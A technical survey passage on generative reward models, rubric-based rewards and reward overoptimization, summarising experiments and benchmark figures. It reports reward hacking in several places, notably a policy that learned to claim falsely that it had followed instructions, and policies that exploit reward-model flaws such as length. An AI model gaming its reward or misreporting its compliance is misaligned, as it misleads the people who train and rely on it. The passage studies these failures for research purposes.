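In practice, the judgements come from the same model, so their errors are not independent. Suppose a misconception makes the model wrong every time on 20% of pairs, and each judgement is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. A single judgement is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is now right on 98% of the other pairs but always wrong on the 20%, which makes 79% overall, and more votes cannot raise accuracy above 80%. Voting can also lower accuracy on pairs the model usually gets wrong. If each judgement has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five has a 32% chance.

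DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from each judgement instead of counting choices. With 32 judgements, an answer's total can be anywhere from 32 to 320, so ties are much rarer than on a scale of 1 to 10. The order of the answers changes each time, to offset any preference the model has for one position. Its average score across the tests rose from 67.9 with one sampled judgement to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. If its errors had been independent, a majority vote of just seven judgements, each 68% accurate, would have been right about 85% of the time. This comparison is rough because some of the tests involve more than two answers, but most of the model's errors evidently recur from one sample to the next.

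The DeepSeek researchers improved on plain voting by training a second model of the same size, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement was correct. They used it to discard the worse half of the 32 judgements before adding up the scores, which raised the average to 72.8. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter model using plain voting with 32 judgements matched a 671-billion-parameter model trained in the same way.

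Voting improved accuracy much less for models that write short judgements. When Hong and colleagues took the majority vote of 16 short judgements, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 67.8% to 68.1% for the model trained on human explanations, and from 67.5% to 68.6% for one trained on explanations by QwQ-32B. The second model used 6,341 tokens in total for its 16 judgements. A single long judgement by Think-RM was more accurate on the same questions, at 75.1%, and used only 1,799 tokens.

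### How much generative models gain from size

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares scalar and generative models of different sizes on seven benchmarks. The paper's own generative model, RM-NLHF, also learns from critiques that people wrote. The table gives average scores. The paper gives an average of 64.8 for the smaller RM-NLHF, but the seven scores it reports average 63.4.

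| Reward model | 7–8 billion parameters | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model | 68.7 | 71.8 (70 billion) |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 (32 billion) |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 | 73.0 (32 billion) |
| Base of RM-R1 and RM-NLHF, without reward training | 52.1 | 66.7 (32 billion) |

Scalar models performed better at the smaller size, but generative models improved much more with size. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models scale better. J1 fits this pattern, since its RM-Bench score rises from 73.4 at 8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 70 billion.

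But the comparison was not controlled. The scalar models had different bases and training data, and the two best came from different developers. The last row of the table also suggests that the generative models' gains came from their base model, which improved by 14.6 points between the two sizes before any training as a reward model, more than either trained model gained.

Small generative models did better than scalar ones when researchers trained both from the same base model on the same data. Think-RM beat its scalar counterpart at 8 billion parameters. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained both types from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the generative one was clearly more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Data is therefore a more likely explanation than size for the scalar models' lead at 7–8 billion parameters. It is still plausible that generative models gain more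 from a stronger base, because a judge that works through a maths problem has to be able to solve it.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and if it is rewarded for its final choice, training then reinforces everything it wrote before the guess. Similar rewards in mathematics mostly don't have this problem, because a model that reaches the right number at the end of a long calculation has probably reasoned correctly.

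Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human ones to measure how often a model chooses correctly but gives a flawed critique. When the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 chose correctly, its critique was flawed 44% of the time. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much stronger general models. In one example, two messages tried to comfort a friend who had lost a job. The human critic objected that the worse one dismissed the friend's pain with phrases like "don't stress too much". The model made a minor complaint about the wording and missed the main problem.

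*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces a measure called rationale consistency, the share of a human expert's reasons that a model also gives. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, such as "exceeds the character limit". The model under test listed its five most important reasons. Another language model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once so that one vague remark could not count several times.

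Two models can choose the same answer for different reasons. When comparing two answers to a request for short advertisements, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the one that the expert preferred. o3's reasons included that the other answer broke the length limit and left out the product's name, and they matched three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini favoured the answer for its emoji and layout, which matched none of them. Across 19 models, the best scores were only around 40%. The paper calls the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model hiding its goals, but shortcuts learned in training are enough to explain these results.

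To train better reasons, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied two rewards:

total reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

The outcome reward is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The rationale reward is average precision, a standard measure from search engines that is higher when the matching reasons come early in the model's list. At each match, the fraction of the model's reasons so far that match is calculated. The reward is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of human reasons. If the expert gave four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the model's fourth and fifth reasons are the ones that match, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

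The researchers trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with this combined reward and one with the outcome reward alone. Rationale consistency rose from 25.1% to 37.2% with the combined reward and fell to 21.1% with the outcome reward alone. In a similar comparison, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other fell to nearly zero under the combined reward. Under the outcome reward it grew from 18% to 62%, apparently because the model had learned to pick an answer first and then praise it.

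The model's choices improved along with its reasons. The combined reward raised its score from 84.9 to 87.1 on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 on JudgeBench. A policy trained with this reward model scored 69.1% on creative-writing prompts, compared with 62.0% for a policy whose reward model had learned from outcomes alone. Dropping the outcome reward did not work, because the model then made choices that contradicted its own reasons.

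This training needs human explanations, which few datasets have. RM-NLHF is designed to work with a small number of them. The reward model earns 1 point for a right choice, plus a bonus if the main arguments in its critique resemble a human's. For pairs without a human critique, a second reward model predicts the bonus, and the researchers keep updating it during training so that it stays accurate as the critiques change. This added 17% to 26% to the training time. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

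The benefit was clearest in best-of-N selection. Wang, Wang and colleagues used reward models to pick from eight programs written by a small model, which on its own solved 77.1% of the problems in the HumanEval+ coding test. Using RM-NLHF to pick raised this to 86.0%, while using a reward model trained only on outcomes lowered it to 75.0%, which is worse than picking at random.

Human reasons are an imperfect standard. In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, people readily justified choices they had not made, so an expert's explanation may not be what led to the label. Even if a model's reasons match human ones, they may not have produced its choice, since a model can learn to write a convincing explanation for a decision it reached in some other way. The gains in accuracy suggest that the model's reasons contribute to its choices, but don't prove it.

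### The cost of writing

Writing a judgement first makes a reward model much slower. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues timed their 8-billion-parameter model, it took 0.12 seconds to choose between two answers directly and 27 seconds when it reasoned first. This difference matters in policy training, which can require many thousands of judgements.

The Fast-Slow Thinking RM uses the slow method only when the fast one gives an uncertain result. The model reads the pair, and the system looks at the probabilities for its first token, as in the labelling method of Bai and colleagues. The system checks how far apart the probabilities of “A” and “B” are and how much probability goes to other tokens. If the gap is small and the other tokens' share is large, it adds the word “tie” to the prompt, which the model has learned to treat as a signal to reason in full. The cut-off for each measure is its average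 on training pairs that the fast method got right.

The researchers trained the model on 20,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The fast method alone averaged 77.6, the slow method 84.2 and the combination 84.3. The Skywork scalar model in the earlier table, which uses the same base model, averaged 83.2.

The combined system was as accurate as full reasoning, but it saved only a modest amount of computation. It used 22.5% fewer tokens and 27% less time on average, because it still used full reasoning on 61% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, where most pairs are difficult, it used only 6% fewer tokens. The system was good at choosing when to use full reasoning. The fast method made 1,523 errors that full reasoning could correct, and the system sent 1,459 of those pairs to full reasoning. In the 64 it missed, the fast method gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

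On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected a wrong first guess for 26% of pairs but overturned a correct one for 18%. A perfect rule for choosing between the first guess and the reasoned answer would have scored 90.3%, compared with 73.0% for the actual combination. Better rules for when to trust the first guess could therefore improve accuracy as well as speed.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Many generative reward models only pick the better of two answers. That is enough for a benchmark of answer pairs, but algorithms such as GRPO need a score for every answer. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment for *RRC*, the generative model's clear lead in ranking answers mostly disappeared when the researchers used the model to train a policy.

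The usual way to get a score is to have the reward model compare each answer with a reference answer and use the probability it assigns to the answer being better. This works poorly when the model reasons first, because the probability ends up close to 0 or 1, as it did for Bai and colleagues' AI labels. An answer slightly better than the reference then gets almost the same reward as one that is far better. Removing the written reasoning makes the probabilities less extreme again but gives up the main advantage of a generative model.

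Wang, Zhu and colleagues base the reward on wins instead of probabilities. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. To reduce noise, the reward model can judge each pair several times and take the majority. If its choices form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method accepts the comparisons with the clearest majorities first and rejects any later one that would complete the cycle.

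Comparing every pair takes much more compute as the number of answers grows. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs and 64 make 2,016, not counting repeated votes. In a version that uses less compute, the researchers compare each answer only with a few fixed reference answers, called anchors. With four anchors, 16 answers need 64 comparisons and 64 answers need 256.

Policies trained with these rewards did better than those trained with probabilities. Scores rose from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2, a test of chat quality, and from 8.0% to 11.2% on the harder ArenaHardV2. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Redux rose from 52.9% to 57.3%.

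Counting wins still ignores how much better one answer is than another. Suppose three answers deserve 9.0, 8.9 and 2.0. They get two wins, one win and none, so the 0.1 gap between the first two counts as much as the 6.9 gap between the second and third. Larger groups help if they contain answers of in-between quality.

*Think Before You Score* (2026), which studies image generation, describes a problem that anchors introduce. When each answer is compared with only a few anchors, its reward depends on which ones the developer picked. For example, a mediocre answer gets full marks if it beats four weak anchors.

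Hong and colleagues skip the conversion and calculate GRPO's advantages directly from the comparisons. When Think-RM gives only a choice, they divide the choice's effect by the length of the judgement, because they assume that a longer judgement means the two answers were closer in quality. After a correction for length, the resulting policy won 31.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval2, compared with 27.5% for a policy trained with a scalar reward model. Without the correction, the figures were 47.2% and 33.1%, so much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

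Another solution is to train on pairs but score answers one at a time, as *Think Before You Score* does for images. The number of judgements then grows in proportion to the number of answers, and each answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers. DeepSeek-GRM also gives each answer its own score, but it uses a ten-point scale, so many answers will tie unless the developer samples several judgements and adds up their scores.

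## Scoring answers against rubrics written by language models

A generative reward model may apply different criteria each time it judges an answer. A rubric fixes the criteria in advance as a list of separate items, usually for one prompt, and the judge applies the same list to every answer. The idea comes from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. In most versions each answer also gets its own score, so developers do not have to turn comparisons into rewards.

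### From marks to a reward

A language model first reads the prompt and writes the criteria, each with a weight for its importance. A second model, the judge, then reads an answer and marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a weight and each c is a mark. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the list is.

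One prompt in the training data for *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is risky. The table shows four of the rubric's seven criteria, their original weights, and the marks for two invented answers. Answer A recommends the safe dose and explains why. Answer B does the calculation correctly but recommends all 780 units.

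| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Answer A scores 9/17, or 0.53, and answer B scores 8/17, or 0.47. If the weight for the safe dose drops from 5 to 3, A scores 7/15, or 0.47, and B scores 8/15, or 0.53. Training would then favour B, which recommends five times the safe dose, because in a weighted sum the points for good arithmetic can offset those lost for a dangerous mistake.

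The judge can mark the criteria one at a time or all together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate marking for its main results to avoid halo effects, where a judge's overall impression affects its marks for individual criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. With a single score, the developer can't see how much each criterion contributed.

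### Criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues generated their rubrics by giving a language model each prompt with a trusted answer and asking what a good response must contain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with rewards based on these rubrics and compared it with one trained on scores from a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without criteria. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. HealthBench favours the method somewhat, because it also uses rubrics and GPT-4o mini judged both the training and test answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

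A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policies were trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference | 35.9% |
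| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one. Using the reference to write the rubric worked best, and the resulting policy did about as well as one trained on the doctors' criteria. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

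### Criteria from contrasts between answers

A reference answer shows what a good response contains, but not where responses usually differ. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues showed a language model the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt and asked for criteria that explained the preference. The model wrote hard rules, taken directly from the prompt, and principles about general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judged the pair using its rubric, and the researchers dropped the example if the model's choice did not match the label. They used the remaining examples to train Rubric-RM, a pair of models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses the rubric to compare answers.

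Rubric-RM, whose models have 8 billion parameters each, averaged 70.1 across ten sets of test pairs, compared with 61.7 for the best 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Rubric-RM's newer base model may explain some of the difference. But the untrained base model scored only 57.7 when it wrote and applied its own rubrics, so the training helped.

Rubrics also helped a judge with no special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9 on its own and 71.3 with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 mini. The largest gain was on prompts with precise instructions, where its score rose from 13.2 to 42.5. Its score on ordinary chat fell from 89.6 to 79.6.

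The researchers also compared Rubric-RM with scalar reward models as a source of training data. They used each model to pick preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on such pairs without scoring new answers during training. Rubric-RM had a clear advantage on IFEval, a test of explicit, checkable instructions such as word limits. The policy averaged 79.5 with Rubric-RM and 76.0 with either of two scalar models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The advantage was very small on two tests of general chat quality, where the policy averaged 48.6 with Rubric-RM and 47.9 with Skywork.

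Rubrics written by contrasting better and worse answers also reproduce errors in the preference labels. For its medical and scientific prompts, *OpenRubrics* used scalar reward models, including one from Skywork-Reward-V2, to decide which answers were better. A rubric that explains those choices may state a scalar model's bias as a criterion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the most useful contrasts are between two very good answers. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the ideal trained policy follows this rule:

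new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

With β at 0.1, training raises the probability of an answer with a reward of 0.9 about 55 times as much as that of an answer with a reward of 0.5. The trained policy therefore mostly writes answers near the top of the scale, so mistakes in ranking these answers harm it most. Rubrics rank these answers poorly, because two good answers often meet every criterion and tie.

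To break ties between strong answers, the researchers first had GPT-4.1 write a rubric from the prompt alone. They used it to score a pool of answers from strong models, asked GPT-4.1 to add criteria that distinguished the top two, and then repeated the process. In one medical case, only one of two tied answers said that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 added this as a criterion.

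On health prompts, a policy trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against Qwen3-8B. Refining the rubrics with one pair of answers from a weaker model raised this to 22.4%, one pair from a stronger model to 26.5%, and four pairs from a varied set of strong models to 34.4%. Training the policy to imitate a strong model's answers gave 25.8%, which was better than using the unrefined rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but HealthBench scores also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. Policies trained with rubrics refined on varied answers also improved for longer before overoptimization began.

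The refined rubrics were still poor at ranking good answers against each other. Scoring with them picked the better of two answers from Qwen3-8B 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. On answers from Qwen3-8B's weaker base model, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

### Criteria from repeated refinement

A poor rubric can make a language model a less accurate judge than it would be with no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o judged 55.6% of JudgeBench pairs correctly without a rubric, but 42.9% when it used criteria it had written from the prompt alone.

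One method shows the rubric writer eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, the writer splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to distinguish between them. The method drops a new criterion if it repeats an existing one, or if it favours an answer from the small Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On average, rubrics grow from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

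The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with each kind of rubric. PPE contains people's votes between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| From the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| *Chasing the Tail* method | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Repeated refinement, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Repeated refinement, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

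On JudgeBench, most of the improvement came from the sample answers, before any refinement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, wrote four of the eight. When GPT-4o wrote all eight, the best result fell from 73.3% to 62.3%, so much of the gain probably came from Gemini's knowledge, which reached the judge through the criteria. On PPE, sample answers alone did not raise accuracy to the level of judging without a rubric, so the gain over that level came from refinement.

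Shen and colleagues also report that rewards rose by up to 160% when they trained policies with the refined rubrics, compared with 10–20% for other rubrics. These figures are weak evidence of quality because each policy's reward came from a different rubric. The policies trained with refined rubrics also scored highest on separate tests, which are better evidence.

### Judges that run code

If both answers in a pair break a word limit, comparing them does not reveal that the limit matters. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026), by two of the *OpenRubrics* researchers, raises this objection to writing criteria by contrasting answers. Its system, ReVeR, writes criteria from the prompt alone, after reasoning about what the user needs and how an answer could fail.

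Rubrics written from the prompt alone had failed badly for GPT-4o, but ReVeR trains its rubric writer. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first wrote rubrics without seeing any answers, then used them to score the two answers in each preference pair separately. Liu and Wang kept the 73% of examples in which the chosen answer scored higher, and trained two 4-billion-parameter models on them, one to write rubrics and one to judge answers.

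The judge can write and run short Python programs. It uses them for criteria that a program can settle, such as word counts, forbidden words and valid formatting, and relies on reading for relevance or quality of reasoning. Each hard rule gets 0 or 1 and each principle gets 0 to 100. The marks combine like this:

score = hard rules met + (sum of principle marks) / (101 × number of principles)

The second part is always less than 1, so a polished answer can't make up for breaking a rule. If the safe dose had been the only hard rule in the bicarbonate example, answer B could not have outscored answer A.

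In one test, the prompt asked for a response that used the letter p at least 15 times. One answer used it 16 times and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted the p's with a program and picked the right answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a rubric model that compares answers by reading them, wrote almost the same criterion but picked the wrong answer every time.

Across eleven sets of test pairs, ReVeR averaged 68.1, compared with 57.0 for its untrained base model and 66.3 for the 8-billion-parameter Rubric-ARM. Its lead over Rubric-ARM was largest on explicit instructions, where it scored 81.4 to 70.8 on pairs built from IFEval. It trailed Rubric-ARM on RewardBench's chat questions, 81.0 to 89.4. Running code probably explains much of the lead on instructions, because TIR-Judge, which also runs code but does not mark criteria separately, scored 83.0 on the same IFEval pairs.

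### Missing criteria, double counting and false marks

Rubrics are attractive mainly because people can inspect them. A doctor who read the bicarbonate rubric could notice that the safe dose had too little weight and correct it, whereas a scalar reward model has no list of criteria to edit. Reading the rubric helps less when the problem is a missing criterion.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. An ordinary AI-written rubric rewarded listing all the companies and describing each one, but had no criterion for admitting that the full task was impractical. An answer with brief notes on companies such as Apple and Amazon could pass. The researchers had a language model write criteria in five roles, including a user, a subject expert and a teacher.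 When GPT-OSS-120B both wrote the criteria and judged the answers, using these roles raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 67.8% to 74.8%.

Omissions seem to be common. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model writing a rubric in one step recovered 52% of the experts' criteria according to one judge model and 42% according to another. First breaking the task into a tree of topics raised these figures to 57% and 44%. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,147 pairs with expert-written criteria, likewise found that AI-written rubrics performed much worse than human ones. The medical rubrics that matched the doctors' results in training had an advantage because the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer.

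Selecting criteria by how well they separate answers can make the problem worse. Qian and colleagues selected revised criteria this way, and also by how consistently judges marked them, and 17.8% of those selected did not fit the task. Liu and Wang found a similar effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward ReVeR's rubric writer for correct choices. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 point, but the rubrics matched expert ones less closely. General qualities, such as accuracy, replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

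Criteria can also overlap. If a rubric asks whether an answer is thorough and whether it covers many points, a long answer will usually earn both marks, so one quality counts twice. Shen and colleagues lower the weights of criteria whose marks tend to rise and fall together. In the simplest case, with two such criteria whose marks vary equally, the weight of each is:

weight = 1 / √(1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of marks. An unrelated criterion keeps a weight of 1. If ρ is 0.9, the two correlated criteria each get a weight of 0.73 and together count as 1.45 criteria instead of 2, so the method reduces double counting but does not remove it.

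Fu and colleagues take the opposite view and delete only criteria with identical wording, because a quality that appears in several roles' criteria may be especially important. The choice of weights can decide a close case, but on average it may not matter much, and choosing better criteria seems to matter more. When Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and marks fixed and applied the overlap adjustment, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and rose from 73.0% to 73.3% with another. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

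Even a complete rubric fails if the judge gives marks an answer has not earned. Qian and colleagues took answers that met every expert criterion, edited each one to break a single criterion, and asked judges which criteria the edited version failed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the broken criterion and no others in 27% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 34%. The test is strict because a single wrong mark anywhere in the rubric counts as failure.

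Training can teach a policy to exploit this weakness. After Liu and Wang trained a policy with Rubric-ARM as the reward model, 56 of its 541 IFEval answers included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. A judge that runs code is partly protected because it can count the words in an answer instead of relying on a claim that the answer meets a word limit.

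### Rubrics compared with overall preferences

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether experts judge better with a rubric or by choosing the better of two answers. They asked 51 lawyers to assess answers to 30 legal tasks. On some tasks, a lawyer scored answers against a rubric written by legal experts, and on others the lawyer compared answers in pairs. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions that differed in, for example, depth, precision and nuance, so that the order of quality was known.

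The lawyers favoured the higher-quality version in 66.9% of direct comparisons, but their rubric scores favoured it only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The gap grew when the researchers combined all the judgements on each task. The correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Majority voting again explains this, because each pair of quality levels had about 17 comparisons per task. A majority of 17 independent votes is right 93% of the time when each vote is 66.9% accurate, but only 64% of the time when each is 54.2% accurate. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for rubric scores.

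The rubrics often failed to distinguish between the versions. Yang and colleagues compared two versions' scores on the same criterion and found a tie about three-quarters of the time. One strong model had written all the versions, so even the weaker ones may have included most of what the rubrics listed.

The higher-quality versions were usually longer, which complicates the result. The researchers replaced the lower-quality version in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, then had lawyers judge the pairs again. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Removing that share of the advantage lowers the 66.9% figure to roughly 56%, only a little above the rubrics' 54.2%. Some of the length may reflect real quality, since a careful legal answer covers more exceptions. But the difference between 0.908 and 0.150 is weak evidence that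 lawyers recognise quality much better without a rubric.

All eight AI judges tested also did better at comparisons than at rubric scoring. GPT-5.4 gave the better versions more points for meeting criteria, but its deductions for faults cancelled the gain.

Yang and colleagues did not train policies, so their results do not show which method gives better rewards. The *OpenRubrics* experiments did compare policies, and rubrics helped most with explicit instructions. Depth and persuasiveness are harder to break into a list of criteria, which may be why comparisons did better on legal writing. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide an overall comparison, which is how Rubric-RM already works.

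## Keeping a reward model accurate while a model is trained against it

Developers usually test a reward model on ordinary answers, but training pushes the policy towards unusual ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that the reward model badly overrates. Only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs include such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy on test pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a best-of-1,000 search has a 63% chance of finding at least one such answer, and the reward model will probably pick it. A policy trained against the reward model can learn to use the phrase in every answer.

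In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert says that an overoptimized run seems healthy, but the policy may write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or repeat rare words that happen to trigger high scores.

Not every error causes overoptimization. Suppose a score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated random error that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that part of any high score is then luck:

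expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the variance of the reward model's error is a quarter of the variance in answer quality, an answer that scores 3.0 points above the mean is on average 2.4 points better than the mean. The score overstates how good the answer is, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because a rule that worked on the training data fails outside it. For example, a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers keeps rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps.

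### Measuring overoptimization

To observe the decline, researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and having humans label them all would cost too much. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the human with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. On these labels they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimized answers against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

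They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(p_trained / p_start) over the new policy's answers. This is the same logarithm that RLHF uses in its penalty for drifting from the starting policy. For best-of-N, a formula gives it directly:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward for best-of-N followed this curve:

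R(d) = d(α − βd)

α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. (This β is not the strength of the drift penalty.) With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.4d, so the gold reward peaks when d is 2.5. The KL divergence is then 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

| Samples (N) | KL | d | Gold reward |
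|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes early. The first 16 samples give about four-fifths of the maximum, and 60,000 samples do slightly worse than 100.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the real curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d). It also moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

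Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined less under optimization. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Quadrupling the amount of data clearly helped, but training four times on the same data made no difference. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

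The experiment leaves out one cause of overoptimization, which is that human labels can be wrong about what people want, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The gold and proxy models were also built on the same family of language models, so they may share errors that a human would notice.

### How far more labels move the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like this:

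gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even perfect use of the labels can only identify the best of those. Once K passes roughly ln M, the labels provide no more information to guide further optimization.

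Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both imply that peak gold reward grows slowly as comparisons are added. Under the square-root formula, matching the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, far more than the 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

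More labels therefore delay overoptimization, but each further delay requires many more labels than the last. The experiments used best-of-N and a simulation of reinforcement learning that reweighted sampled answers, so the formula has not yet been tested on policies that were actually trained.

### Penalties and short training stages

A developer can also stop training before the gold score peaks. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy has much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same, and the penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

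Amazon's *Rufus-Air* recipe limits the policy's exposure to the reward model by using it last. Of the eight training stages, mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers, come early, and training against the Skywork reward model comes at the end. The developers released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of this final stage. Its win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on general prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, with a separate language model as the judge. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

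Filtering the prompts also limited the damage. Training on an unfiltered set made the policy worse at coding and at following instructions. Prompts with complex requirements were unsuitable because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met those requirements. Leaving such prompts out avoids training the policy on unreliable scores but does not make the reward model more accurate.

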